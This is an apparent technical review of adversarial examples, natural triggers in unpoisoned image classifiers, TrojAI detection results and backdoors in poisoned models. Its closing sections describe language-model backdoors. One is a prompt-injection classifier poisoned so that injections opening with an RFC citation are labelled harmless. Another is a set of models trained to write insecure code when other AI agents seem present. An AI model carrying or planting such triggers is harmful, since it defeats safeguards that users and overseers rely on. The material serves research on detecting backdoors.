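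Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding a "fooling images" label and retraining. On digits this didn't help, even after 15 rounds, when the new class made up a quarter of the training data. On ImageNet, the network's median confidence on newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures into the new class. People had bred these pictures using the same kind of formula that generated the fooling images, so the network had at least partly learned to recognise the style that formula produces.

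These networks are now very old, and AlexNet misclassified 42.6% of its ImageNet test images. Later training methods did better against this attack. For example, Hein and colleagues' worst-case noise training removed nearly all of a network's confidence on optimised noise, but it helped much less with adversarial photographs.

### One perturbation for many photographs

To find a universal perturbation in a clean model, the algorithm in *Universal adversarial perturbations* goes through a set of photographs with a single perturbation $v$. Whenever $v$ fails to change the label of a photograph $x_i$, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change $\Delta v_i$ that does, and updates

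$$v \leftarrow P(v + \Delta v_i)$$

where $P$ shrinks the result back to the permitted size.

The search for perturbations used 10,000 training images, and no pixel could change by more than 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. The perturbations were then tested on 50,000 other images, and they changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of them across six networks. A perturbation for GoogLeNet found using only 500 images, fewer than the number of classes, still changed more than 30% of the labels.

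The search accepted any change of label, but the new labels weren't evenly spread. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its perturbed images received. The arrows formed separate groups, and within a group they mostly pointed to the same label. The researchers called these labels dominant and suggested that each occupies a large region of the space of images.

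Later work found the same thing with other search methods. In *FG-UAP* (2022), the most frequent label was always the one the network gave when shown only the perturbation. This suggests that the perturbation has image features of its own, which outweigh those of the photograph. *Dominant Patterns* (2021) showed that an attacker needs neither labels nor the original training images. Patterns computed from substitute images did about as well as the best attacks that used labels.

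These experiments support only a weaker form of the claim that one fixed pattern can steer most inputs in a clean model. The search found several dominant labels, which nobody had chosen in advance. The results therefore don't show that a small pattern exists for a label an attacker wants, such as "speed limit".

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a single optimised perturbation changed 85% of the labels a network called CaffeNet gave to photographs, while a random perturbation of equal length changed only 10%. They then computed the shortest step that changes the label for each of many images, and found that most of these steps lie close to a small set of shared directions. A random mixture of the 100 most important directions changed nearly 38% of the labels on new images. The boundaries around different photographs are therefore partly aligned, much as in the two-layer theorems,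 which is why one perturbation works on so many of them.

The perturbations also worked on other networks. One computed for VGG-19 changed more than half the labels assigned by each of the other five. Training on perturbed images cut the success rate of a newly computed perturbation from 93.7% to 76.2%, but further rounds brought no improvement.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

If separately trained networks respond to the same patterns, the patterns may contain something typical of the target class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this directly in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

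Their definition of a feature is broad. It is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two labels, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

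A feature can help predict the label without being robust. Ordinary training rewards any feature that helps, whether or not it is robust.

Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that a normally trained network gave it a wrong label, then stored the image with that label. A picture that any person would call a dog might now be labeled a cat. They trained a new network from scratch on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

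In one version of the experiment, each image got a wrong label chosen at random. In the other, all images of a class got the same wrong label, so every dog might be labeled "cat". The second version is a harder test because the features that make a dog look like a dog now reliably predict the label "cat", and a network that relied on them would misclassify real dogs.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
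|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, one fixed wrong label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new networks must have learned what cats look like from the small alterations, since nothing else in the images pointed to the right answer. Gabriel Goh found that the alterations in the random version also add a little information to the robust features, enough for some accuracy on the test set. The fixed version's 43.7% is more convincing because its robust features point to the wrong class.

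Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training images to keep only the features used by a network that had learned to resist attacks. A network trained normally on these images had good accuracy and some resistance to attacks.

So steering an image towards "cat" can mean adding real evidence for "cat", of a fragile kind that people mostly don't notice, although *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts that people asked to guess which label a computer would give to an adversarial image did well above chance on most of the images tested. Such evidence also explains why attacks made for one network transfer to others. Five network designs learned to different degrees from the altered images, and attacks made for the original network transferred most often to the designs that had learned the most.

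### Adversarial examples without useful features

Not every adversarial example works this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations designed not to transfer to other networks, and found that a network trained on them doesn't learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues report this result in their own paper and accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. They also take it as support for their account of transfer, since the perturbations that failed to train a new network were ones that didn't transfer.

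*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these cases adversarial bugs. A bug is a blind spot specific to one set of weights, and it neither adds nor removes any feature of the data. Another network trained on the same data may not have it. The untrained directions in the previous section's linear model would produce such bugs, because their weights still have their random initial values.

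If a strange pattern found in a supplier's model uses fragile features of the target class, other clean models trained on similar data should often respond to it too. If the pattern is a bug, they probably won't. They wouldn't respond to a planted trigger either, so a pattern that works on only one model is not proof of tampering.

### Features that share directions inside the network

Two papers from 2025 look for the cause inside the network. Both start from superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions to store them in. The features then can't all have perpendicular directions, so some of them overlap. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$ (of length 1), a later layer that reads feature $j$ gets

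$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \, (v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small, because an ordinary image contains only a few of the features at once.

A network can store four classes in two dimensions, with "stop" pointing right, "speed limit" up, "warning" left and "parking" down. If an image has evidence of 1.0 for "stop" and 0.9 for "speed limit", the network reads both values correctly because their directions are perpendicular, and it outputs "stop". Adding 0.2 of evidence for "warning", which points in the opposite direction from "stop", lowers the reading for "stop" to 0.8, so the network outputs "speed limit". The image still has more evidence for "stop" than for any other class, and its evidence for "speed limit" has not changed.

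In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built small networks of this type, for which they could calculate the correct label after any change to the input. They derived the best attack from the overlaps and compared it with attacks found by optimisation. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, against about zero for random directions. When each class had its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

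Results from the same networks also help explain why attacks transfer between networks. When features occurred independently in the training data, each network arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features were strongly correlated, the networks all learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the logits. An attack that changed the predicted label from truck to car also lowered the logit for "horse" and raised the logit for "ship". When the layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps predicted such side effects with a correlation of 0.89, but the network was only 58.7% accurate. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16.

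Without a narrow layer, increasing weight decay made the network use fewer dimensions, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay therefore seems to have two opposite effects. It removes the untrained weights that made the linear model easy to attack, but a large amount can force the learned features to overlap.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small networks that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions, more superposition generally went with more vulnerability, and training on adversarial examples reduced both. In ResNet18, a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether training for robustness affects superposition. Versions trained to resist attacks had internal activity that was easier to break down into separate features, which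 they interpret as less superposition. They concede that nobody can yet vary superposition directly in a real network and measure the effect on robustness.

Stevinson and colleagues' account also covers the mislabelled images of Ilyas and colleagues. A perturbation towards "cat" would consist of many useful features that interfere with one another, and a new network could learn from those features. The two groups still disagree about where fragility comes from. Ilyas and colleagues treat a fragile feature as a property of the data, while Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what it overlaps with. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, and they expect other causes to matter more in some networks. Their results support this claim much better than the stronger claim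 that superposition is the main cause.

### Drift towards one constant answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied unfamiliar inputs that, unlike all those discussed so far, were not optimised. The inputs included noisy photographs, sketches of ImageNet objects and product reviews by new customers. Across eight datasets and several network designs, the researchers measured how easily a simple classifier could tell each set of inputs from the training data, and how far the network's outputs were from the best constant answer.

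The best constant answer is the output that would give the lowest training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For an ordinary classifier it is just the share of each label in the training data:

$$p_k = \frac{n_k}{N}$$

where $n_k$ of the $N$ training examples have label $k$. With ten equally common labels, this is 10% for each. Kang and colleagues found that the outputs generally moved closer to this answer as the inputs became less familiar.

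Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the size of the signal inside the network. A layer multiplies its incoming features by weights and adds constants, called biases. Training lines the weights up with the features of the training data. The features of an unfamiliar input match the weights less well, so the products are smaller, and the signal shrinks further with each layer until the biases mostly determine the output. When the researchers set the signal in a late layer to zero, the network's output was close to the best constant answer.

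This limits the claim that unseen inputs receive a trained label with high confidence. They always receive a trained label, but the confidence often falls. Hein and colleagues' theorem still holds, since it concerns inputs scaled up without limit. Drift can also favour one label. If 60% of a network's training images are speed-limit signs, the best constant answer ranks "speed limit" highest, and many odd inputs may get that label even if nobody intended it.

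Kang and colleagues used the drift to make a network abstain on unfamiliar inputs. They trained it to predict a reward for each possible answer: 1 for the correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common labels, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so a network that drifts towards it will abstain. The network abstained more often as inputs became less familiar, although its training data contained no unfamiliar examples.

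The familiarity hypothesis explains low scores in a similar way. Training gives a network detectors for features that distinguish its own classes, such as fur or wheels, but not for features that never appeared in training. A new kind of object therefore stands out only because it lacks familiar features, which lowers all the logits. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes strongly activated about ten features on average, while images of the other four classes strongly activated about six.

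If the hypothesis is right, blurring a familiar object should make it look new to the network. In a test on photographs, blurring cut the separation score between familiar and new objects from 0.67 to 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing. The network should also miss a new object next to a familiar one, because the familiar one supplies the usual features. New classes that closely resemble trained ones should cause errors too. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for the network's tendency to give such objects the label of the similar trained class with high confidence.

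An attacker could also add familiar features on purpose. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) studies attacks on familiarity scores, including the largest softmax probability.

### How drift and steering can both hold

Kang and colleagues also found that the outputs for adversarial inputs don't drift toward the constant answer. They altered handwritten digits with a single optimisation step. The altered digits were easier to tell from the training data than ordinary test digits were, yet their outputs were further from the constant answer. The signal was also larger in every layer, whereas for rotated digits it had shrunk in the later layers. They suggest that optimisation produces features that match the weights unusually well.

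Gorton and Lewis saw something similar in the last stage of ResNet18. Ordinary images activated about 126 features there, and images altered by a strong multi-step attack activated about 351. A single-step attack raised the number only to 128, so not every attack causes a large increase.

The number of possible directions explains why random changes so rarely have this effect. For a small change of length $s$, let $g$ be the slope of the gap between the target logit and the current highest one. Moving along $g$ changes the gap by $s\lVert g \rVert$. A random step of the same length typically changes it by only about

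$$\frac{s \lVert g \rVert}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs. For an image with 150,528 inputs, the optimised step is about 388 times as effective.

*Universal adversarial perturbations* reports that the average ImageNet photograph has a length of about 50,000 when its pixel values are treated as a vector. A random perturbation must have a length of about 20,000 to change the label of a typical photograph. By the same square-root rule, a perturbation made for that one photograph needs a length of only about 50. The universal perturbation, a fixed pattern that changed 85% of labels, had a length of 2,000, which is about 40 times the length needed for a single photograph but a tenth of the length needed with random noise.

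Unfamiliar inputs usually drift towards a constant answer, but steering requires only that some exceptions exist. Optimisation can find these exceptions, though Kang and colleagues came across one without it. They trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs, then added impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the picture. The network's estimates moved away from the constant answer, towards higher ages. Kang and colleagues think the network may have learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, a simple texture can push many inputs the same way when it happens to resemble a feature the network uses.

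Drift helps a filter that rejects low-confidence inputs, at least when the inputs are strange by accident. Trigger inversion searches by optimisation, so it tends to find the exceptions that do not drift. The general tendency to drift is therefore little reason to expect that trigger inversion will find nothing in a clean model.

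## Triggers found in models that nobody poisoned

In 2022, Tao and colleagues searched 56 clean models downloaded from the internet and found at least one natural trigger in each. Evaluators in the TrojAI programme later searched a set of traffic-sign models and concluded that natural triggers are weaker than planted ones. The two groups searched different models under different rules, which explains much of their disagreement.

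### A survey of 56 downloaded models

The survey covered 40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two models that analyse program code. Twenty of the image classifiers were ImageNet models from the official website of PyTorch, a widely used software library. The other 20 were CIFAR-10 models from two popular code repositories.

Nobody knows in advance what a natural trigger looks like, so Tao and colleagues used 20 published backdoor attacks as templates. For each kind of planted trigger, such as a small patch or a colour filter, they searched clean models for a natural trigger of the same kind.

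One of the patches they found works on VGG16, an ImageNet classifier. It covers about 22 by 22 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, or 0.9% of the area, and made the network give the target label to 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images. A patch planted in a poisoned ImageNet model, by comparison, covered 4.6% of the image. In a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the labels of 90% of the test reviews. This task is easier, though, because with only two labels, anything that pushes a review away from "positive" also pushes it towards "negative".

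Tao and colleagues define a backdoor vulnerability by four conditions. There must be a transformation $g$ of the input, the trigger, such that:

- the model is accurate on ordinary inputs;
- an input with the trigger gets the target label;
- the same transformation works on most inputs, either of every class or of one victim class;
- people would still give the altered input its original label, even if they notice the change.

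In symbols, three average losses must be small:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x), y)] \le \eta, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(g(x)), y_t)] \le \tau, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\ell(f^{(h)}(g(x)), f^{(h)}(x))] \le \gamma$$

Here $f$ is the model, $y_t$ is the target label and $f^{(h)}$ is a person's judgement. The middle inequality covers both the second and third conditions, since the average loss is small only if the trigger works on most inputs.

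A computer can't evaluate a person's judgement, so in practice Tao and colleagues replaced the last condition with a limit $\beta$ on the size $\Phi$ of the change. They measured size differently for each kind of trigger. For a patch it is the number of changed pixels, for a faint overlay the largest change to any pixel, and for a colour filter a distance between features. The search then minimises

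$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(g(x)), y_t) + \lambda k \left(\frac{\Phi}{\beta}\right)^b\right]$$

with $b$ greater than 1. If $b$ were 10, a trigger 20% over the limit would have a penalty of about $6.2\,\lambda k$, and one 20% under it only about $0.1\,\lambda k$. The search can therefore use almost all of the permitted size at little cost.

This definition covers much more than universal perturbations. A natural trigger has to produce a particular label, not just any wrong one, but it can be plainly visible and can change different pixels in different images as long as it follows the same rule. Tao and colleagues also found a kind of trigger that none of their templates included. It alters an image's frequencies, which adds a pattern like raindrops or ripples, and it gave an average of 89.4% of images the same label across 20 CIFAR-10 models.

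The table shows the results for image triggers, averaged over the 20 CIFAR-10 models. For each model, it uses the most successful trigger of each kind among the few target labels or pairs of classes that Tao and colleagues tried. Guessing would give 10%.

| Kind of trigger | What it does to the image | Success on all classes | Success on one victim class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Replaces a small fixed area | 88.3% | 94.5% |
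| Dynamic patch | Replaces a small area that depends on the image | 83.6% | 89.2% |
| Input-aware | Changes a few pixels, in a shape that depends on the image | 57.7% | 47.4% |
| Composite | Replaces half the image | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Warping (WaNet) | Bends lines slightly | 31.5% | 44.5% |
| Invisible | Adds faint noise everywhere | 95.5% | 91.2% |
| Blend | Fades in a second picture or pattern | 86.4% | 94.7% |
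| Reflection | Imitates a reflection in glass | 79.7% | 83.9% |
| Stripes (SIG) | Adds faint wave-shaped stripes | 68.7% | 73.5% |
| Filter | Changes the colours, like a photo app | 68.0% | 81.2% |
| Style (DFST) | Changes the lighting or overall style | 89.8% | 96.6% |

The composite result is the least surprising, because someone who sees half of a car replaced with half of an aeroplane might change the label too. These triggers therefore barely meet the fourth condition. In contrast, Tao and colleagues concluded that warping has no natural counterpart, and suggested that such distortions don't occur in real images.

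All 14 text classifiers had triggers of at most ten words with success rates above 80%. Both code-analysis models had triggers of five program instructions with success rates also above 80%.

The total came to 315 natural triggers, while three existing scanners found 24, 53 and 65 in the same models. The difference mostly reflects what each scanner looked for, since the existing scanners found only patches. The total also depends on the counting rule, which counted a natural trigger if it was no larger than the planted trigger of the same kind. Tao and colleagues don't state a minimum success rate.

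In 2024 the same group, led from Purdue University, published a peer-reviewed version of the survey, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues). It calls natural backdoors "inherent backdoors", leaves out the two code-analysis models and adds new experiments on the causes. It reports the same 315 triggers, so it isn't an independent replication.

*Securing Code Understanding* (2026) later applied the same definition to language models that read program code. In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, Cerreta and Costa (2026) altered inputs to make unmodified classifiers perform a second task they weren't trained for. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) use the term "natural backdoor" in an unrelated sense in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*. They mean everyday objects that already appear in photographs and can serve as triggers once someone poisons the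 data by relabeling those photographs.

### Why clean models have triggers

Tao and colleagues think the training data is the main cause of these triggers. To test this, they searched for triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models at once, then tried them on other models with different designs. Most had success rates above 70%. The weakest was a feature-level trigger, similar to a colour filter, which still worked on about half of the images for three of the models.

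However, a search over three models at once favours triggers that transfer, because it would discard a pattern that exploits a quirk of one network and fails on the other two. The experiment therefore shows that some triggers come from the shared data, but not that most do.

In a better test in the 2024 version, Tao and colleagues trained three models, each on a random 80% of the data, and searched each one separately for a patch. All three patches consisted mostly of blue pixels, and each had a success rate between 80.9% and 96.3% on the other two models. Any two of the models shared about 80% of their training images.

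They also compared a vision transformer with ResNet-50, an older design. A patch found on the transformer worked on 80.4% of images with the transformer and 72.4% with ResNet-50. Patches found on ResNet-50 rarely worked on the transformer. The transformer's patch contained visible features of the target class, while ResNet-50's looked like random pixels. This fits the distinction between shared fragile features and bugs specific to one network, and natural triggers seem to include both.

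Training settings mattered less. Tao and colleagues retrained one model with different batch sizes, learning rates and other settings, then tested their existing triggers on the retrained versions. With the smallest batch size, the triggers' success rate fell by about 20 percentage points but mostly stayed at or above 50%.

Reese and colleagues tried to measure directly how much a clean model depends on accidents in its data. They give the example of a satellite-image classifier that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An army could build a pitch on a base so that the model labels the base as a school. Their score compares the model's error rates on one class under two conditions, such as images taken in a certain hour and images taken at any other time:

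$$S = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are the two error rates, $n$ and $n'$ are the numbers of images, and $p^*$ is the error rate for both groups together. The score measures how certain the difference between the error rates is, so it rises with the number of images even if the difference stays the same. With error rates of 40% and 20%, the score is about 3.1 for 100 images in each group and about 9.8 for 1,000, although the model is no more vulnerable.

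Reese and colleagues tried the method on a classifier of about 60 kinds of site. For military facilities, they got scores of −14.3 for images taken between 8 and 9 o'clock and −15.5 for a band of longitudes, where the model made fewer errors. The method treats hour and location as independent, which is doubtful. Satellites often pass over a place at about the same local time each day, so if the hours are in universal time, they depend on longitude, and the two scores may reflect the same thing.

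The score also counts any error, whatever label the model gives, and it covers features an army can't change, such as the longitude of a base. So it is better suited to finding weak spots in a model than to finding triggers. Reese and colleagues call the work exploratory and leave open whether models with high scores cause more false positives.

### Attempts to remove natural triggers

If the cause is in the data, retraining might help. Tao and colleagues tried hardening, a method that repeatedly searches for triggers during training and teaches the model to give the correct label despite them. They hardened one CIFAR-10 model against patches and, in a separate run, against feature-level triggers, then searched each version for triggers again.

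| Version of the model | Accuracy | Patch | Dynamic patch | Composite | Filter | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 95.0% | 75.4% | 100.0% | 47.6% | 89.9% |
| Hardened against patches | 91.0% | 26.9% | 11.5% | 100.0% | 35.9% | 73.3% |
| Hardened against feature-level triggers | 92.0% | 82.1% | 52.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% |

Hardening worked best against triggers similar to those used in training, and it lowered accuracy by one to two percentage points. Composite triggers still worked every time. In 2022, Tao and colleagues wrote that hardening can remove the vulnerabilities they studied. In the 2024 version, they wrote only that it might remove them "to some extent", which fits the table better.

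Ordinary adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small changes to the whole image, helped less. Tao and colleagues tested five ImageNet models trained this way. On the models with weaker training, patches within the size limit still had success rates above 70%. On the model with the strongest training, the search needed a patch larger than the limit, but that model was only 56.1% accurate, compared with 75.8% for a normal one. Stronger training did not consistently weaken feature-level triggers, which worked on 20% of images at one strength and 60% at a higher one.

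### Patch tests on traffic-sign models

The TrojAI programme ran competitions in which teams had to tell poisoned models from clean ones. A clean model with a strong natural trigger might have distorted the scores, so the evaluators looked for such triggers in the Round 11 models, which classify traffic signs placed on random background scenes. The planted trigger in each poisoned model was either a small polygon on the sign or a colour filter over the whole image.

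Reese and colleagues describe how the evaluators optimised patches for both clean and poisoned models. For each attack they picked a victim class at random, then searched for a patch that made the model misclassify signs of that class and made its wrong answers agree. They put some patches in the top right corner of the background and others on the sign itself:

| Patch size | In the background (image of 256 by 256 pixels) | On the sign |
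|---|---|---|
| Large | 48 by 48 pixels, 3.5% of the image | 50–75% of the sign |
| Medium | 32 by 32 pixels, 1.6% of the image | 35–50% of the sign |
| Small | 16 by 16 pixels, 0.4% of the image | 5–15% of the sign |

The small patches on the sign are the closest match to the planted polygons. The evaluators ran every attack five times from different random starts.

Large background patches had consistently high success rates. Reese and colleagues suggest that the model treated such a patch as the main sign in the picture. Medium background patches were slightly less successful, and their results varied more between models. For small background patches, the median success rate across the five runs was typically below 20%, though a few models were much easier to fool. Small patches were more successful on the sign than in the background.

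Clean and poisoned models gave similar results overall, with slightly lower success on the poisoned ones. But only poisoned models had a group of small and medium sign patches with unusually high success. The evaluators therefore looked at the small sign patches that had worked on more than 80% of images in poisoned models. When the victim class had a planted trigger, 73% of the patches produced that trigger's target label, and most of these also looked like the planted polygon, so the search had rediscovered the trigger. When the victim class had no planted trigger, 18% of the patches produced the target label of some planted trigger.

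The evaluators then removed every patch that shared a victim class or target label with a planted trigger. The remaining patches had similar success rates for clean and poisoned models at every size and position.

Reese and colleagues add that no small sign patch "having the same source or target label as an intentional trigger" exceeded 80%. As printed, this contradicts their results, since many of the patches above 80% shared a label with a planted trigger. They probably left out a "not" and meant that no other small patch exceeded 80%. Even that claim is hard to reconcile with the 18% figure, because if the figure refers only to patches above 80%, the other 82% were strong patches unrelated to any planted trigger. The 80% ceiling is therefore uncertain, although the overall similarity between clean and poisoned models doesn't depend on it.

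### Strange patches that nobody optimised

Any of these patches might have worked simply because the model had never seen anything like it. To test this, the evaluators replaced the optimised patches with plain black patches, random noise or a traffic sign that wasn't among the model's classes.

In the background, black and noise patches had no effect at any size. The unfamiliar sign had some effect but did much worse than an optimised patch. On the sign itself, all three did better, and black was the most effective of the three. But at smaller sizes, noise and the unfamiliar sign almost always had success rates below 10%, while black occasionally did better. Optimised patches were the most successful in every comparison.

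A patch rarely acts as a trigger just because it is new to the model. The partial success of black patches doesn't contradict this, since a large black patch also hides much of what the model needs to recognise the sign. The result is consistent with how models tend to move towards a constant answer on unfamiliar inputs, unless someone optimises those inputs.

### Are natural triggers as strong as planted ones?

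Tao and colleagues call natural backdoors "as dangerous as" planted ones, because an attacker can exploit both in the same way. Reese and colleagues conclude in their TrojAI report that planted triggers are "effectively a different class of attack", but they also write in the executive summary that natural trojans can potentially be exploited "just like the deliberately planned triggers". TrojAI partly funded the 2024 version of Tao and colleagues' survey, and several of the survey's researchers are among the TrojAI report's many authors.

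When the patches are of similar size, the results differ less than the conclusions do. The survey's example of a planted ImageNet patch covered 4.6% of the image, and a natural patch counted if it was no larger than its planted counterpart. TrojAI's large background patches covered 3.5% and also had consistently high success rates. The evidence that natural triggers are weaker comes mainly from small patches, especially those on the sign.

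The survey's searches were also less constrained than TrojAI's. Its patches stayed in the same place in every image, while TrojAI's sign patches had to work on signs in different positions and scenes. When the survey's patches had to change with the image, their average success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.3% to 83.6%. The survey also included filters, overlays and style changes, which the TrojAI evaluators never tried. Its datasets were ordinary photographs of many kinds of object, and none of its models classified traffic signs.

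The number of victim classes doesn't explain the gap. TrojAI's patches only had to work on one class, which should be easier than working on all of them. In the survey, the best one-class patches did beat the best all-class patches, by 94.5% to 88.3%. But one-class patches generally did worse across all the pairs of classes that Tao and colleagues tried. They suggest that models separate some pairs by more robust features, so a randomly chosen victim class can be hard to attack.

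The way each group reported its results therefore matters. The survey's table gives the best result for each model among several target labels. TrojAI reported both the median and the maximum of five runs. The best result is the relevant one for an attacker who doesn't care which wrong label appears. But an attacker who wants a model to label stop signs as speed-limit signs needs that particular pair to work, and the survey's figures probably overstate the chances of that.

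Round 11 may also have been unusually favourable for clean models. Some of its models had adversarial training, and at least half of the competing teams misjudged only one of its 108 clean models, compared with up to 14% in other rounds.

The planted triggers in the comparison weren't typical either. Reese and colleagues say the programme engineered its triggers to work almost 100% of the time. In two later rounds with language models, it left out poisoned models whose triggers weren't reliable enough. Planted triggers can be much weaker. The TrojAI report also describes a 2024 competition that used an image classifier with 16 planted triggers. Four were patches, which worked on 92% to 98% of images, and eight were everyday objects, such as a fork or an apple, which worked on only 18% to 43%. The natural patch in VGG16 worked 93.82% of the time, more often than any of those eight objects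 and about as often as the planted stickers in the original stop-sign experiment.

There is better evidence that the two kinds of trigger work differently inside a model. Tao and colleagues tested STRIP, a defence that overlays an input with clean images and checks whether the label stays the same. An input with a planted trigger usually keeps its label. Against natural patches that worked on all classes, STRIP caught more than 80% of the altered images in only 3 of 20 ImageNet models. Fine-pruning, which removes units that clean images rarely activate, also hardly affected natural triggers. Tao and colleagues say that natural triggers can be as easy to exploit as planted ones, but that both defences fail against them because they use features the model learned for its ordinary task.

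No single success rate lets trigger inversion separate planted triggers from natural ones. A small patch that works almost every time when placed on the sign would be suspicious in a Round 11 model, because clean models of that kind rarely seem to have one. But in VGG16, a patch that covers 0.9% of the image and works 94% of the time isn't evidence of tampering. A detector therefore needs a threshold based on clean models that were trained similarly and searched under the same limits on trigger size, shape and position.

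## Experiments on what a poisoned model learns beyond the planted trigger

In poisoned traffic-sign models, the TrojAI evaluators found some patches that produced a planted trigger's target label without looking like the planted polygon. These patches are alternative triggers, which are patterns the attacker never used that still produce the backdoor's target label. Alternative triggers help a detector, since finding any one of them could expose the backdoor. But they also make repair harder, because a model that no longer reacts to the planted trigger may still react to others.

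### Which rule the poisoned examples teach

The training algorithm treats poisoned examples like any others. It minimises

$$\sum_i \ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \sum_j \ell(f(g(x_j)), y_t)$$

where the first sum covers the clean examples, $g$ adds the trigger and $y_t$ is the target label. The trigger is a highly predictive feature, so a network that detects it can make the second sum very small. But the loss doesn't depend on how the network detects it. In the stop-sign experiment, "a yellow square of exactly this size" and "anything yellow near the bottom of a sign" would fit the data equally well, provided that no clean image contradicts the broader rule. The real Post-it note wasn't an exact copy of the square in the training images, and it worked anyway.

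*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested which rule a small language model had learned. The model was trained to label prompts as harmless or as "injections", which try to slip unwanted instructions into an AI system. To the 546 clean training examples, Lelle added injections that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and were labelled harmless. (RFCs are numbered documents that define internet standards.) The table shows how often the model labelled injections with other openings as harmless.

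| Text placed before the injection | No poisoned examples | 15 | 20 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planted phrase | 0% | 25% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Another RFC, with a section number | 0% | 16% | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| An RFC without a section number | 0% | 11% | 20% | 81% | 90% |
| Another standard, with a section number | 0% | 8% | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| A section number alone | 0% | 4% | 0% | 3% | 5% |

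With 50 poisoned examples, the model had learned something close to "mentions an RFC", which is broader than the exact planted phrase but narrower than citing any technical standard. With 20 examples, other RFC citations triggered the backdoor only half as often as the planted phrase, so the rule seems to have become broader as the backdoor became more reliable.

The learned rule also depends on the model. When Lelle used the same trigger on Llama 3.2 1B, a model from another family, the model learned to react to the lower-case word "per" at the start. Openings with that word set off the planted behavior 90% of the time, and other openings did so 5% of the time. A different planted phrase, made of common words, still worked after some changes of wording, but no other category of phrase worked.

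In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues found similar differences when they gave poisoned language models only part of a trigger. The trigger had five tokens, the units of text a model reads. A single token activated the backdoor about half the time in the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M. Three or more tokens often activated it in Llama 3.1 8B, and Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. In an earlier paper, *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), the phrase "tell me seriously" worked on 99% of inputs and "seriously" alone on 21%.

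More varied poisoned examples may teach a model a broader rule. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) trained models to write insecure code when the context suggested they were working alongside other AI agents. One model was trained on a wide range of clues to the presence of other agents, and another on a narrow range. When tested on five kinds of clue absent from training, the first wrote insecure code 97.6% of the time and the second 18.5%. The wide training set was also larger, so variety may not be the only cause of the difference.

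### Patches the attacker never chose

In image classifiers, alternative triggers can work better than the planted one. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) looked for alternative triggers without access to the planted trigger or the training data. They made adversarial examples for a version of each classifier that was less sensitive to noise. In poisoned models, these images often contained conspicuous coloured areas. They chose colours or cut out pieces by hand and used them as patches on other images.

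In a two-class ImageNet classifier, an alternative patch worked on 98.8% of images and the planted trigger on 91.6%. With five classes, the figures were 89.2% and 72.6%. The alternative patch worked more often than the planted trigger in all six combinations of poisoning method and number of classes, while randomly cut pieces worked on 8% to 20% of images. The test sets were small (50 images for two classes and 200 for five), but each alternative patch was a fixed pattern that worked on many images, so it was also a trigger.

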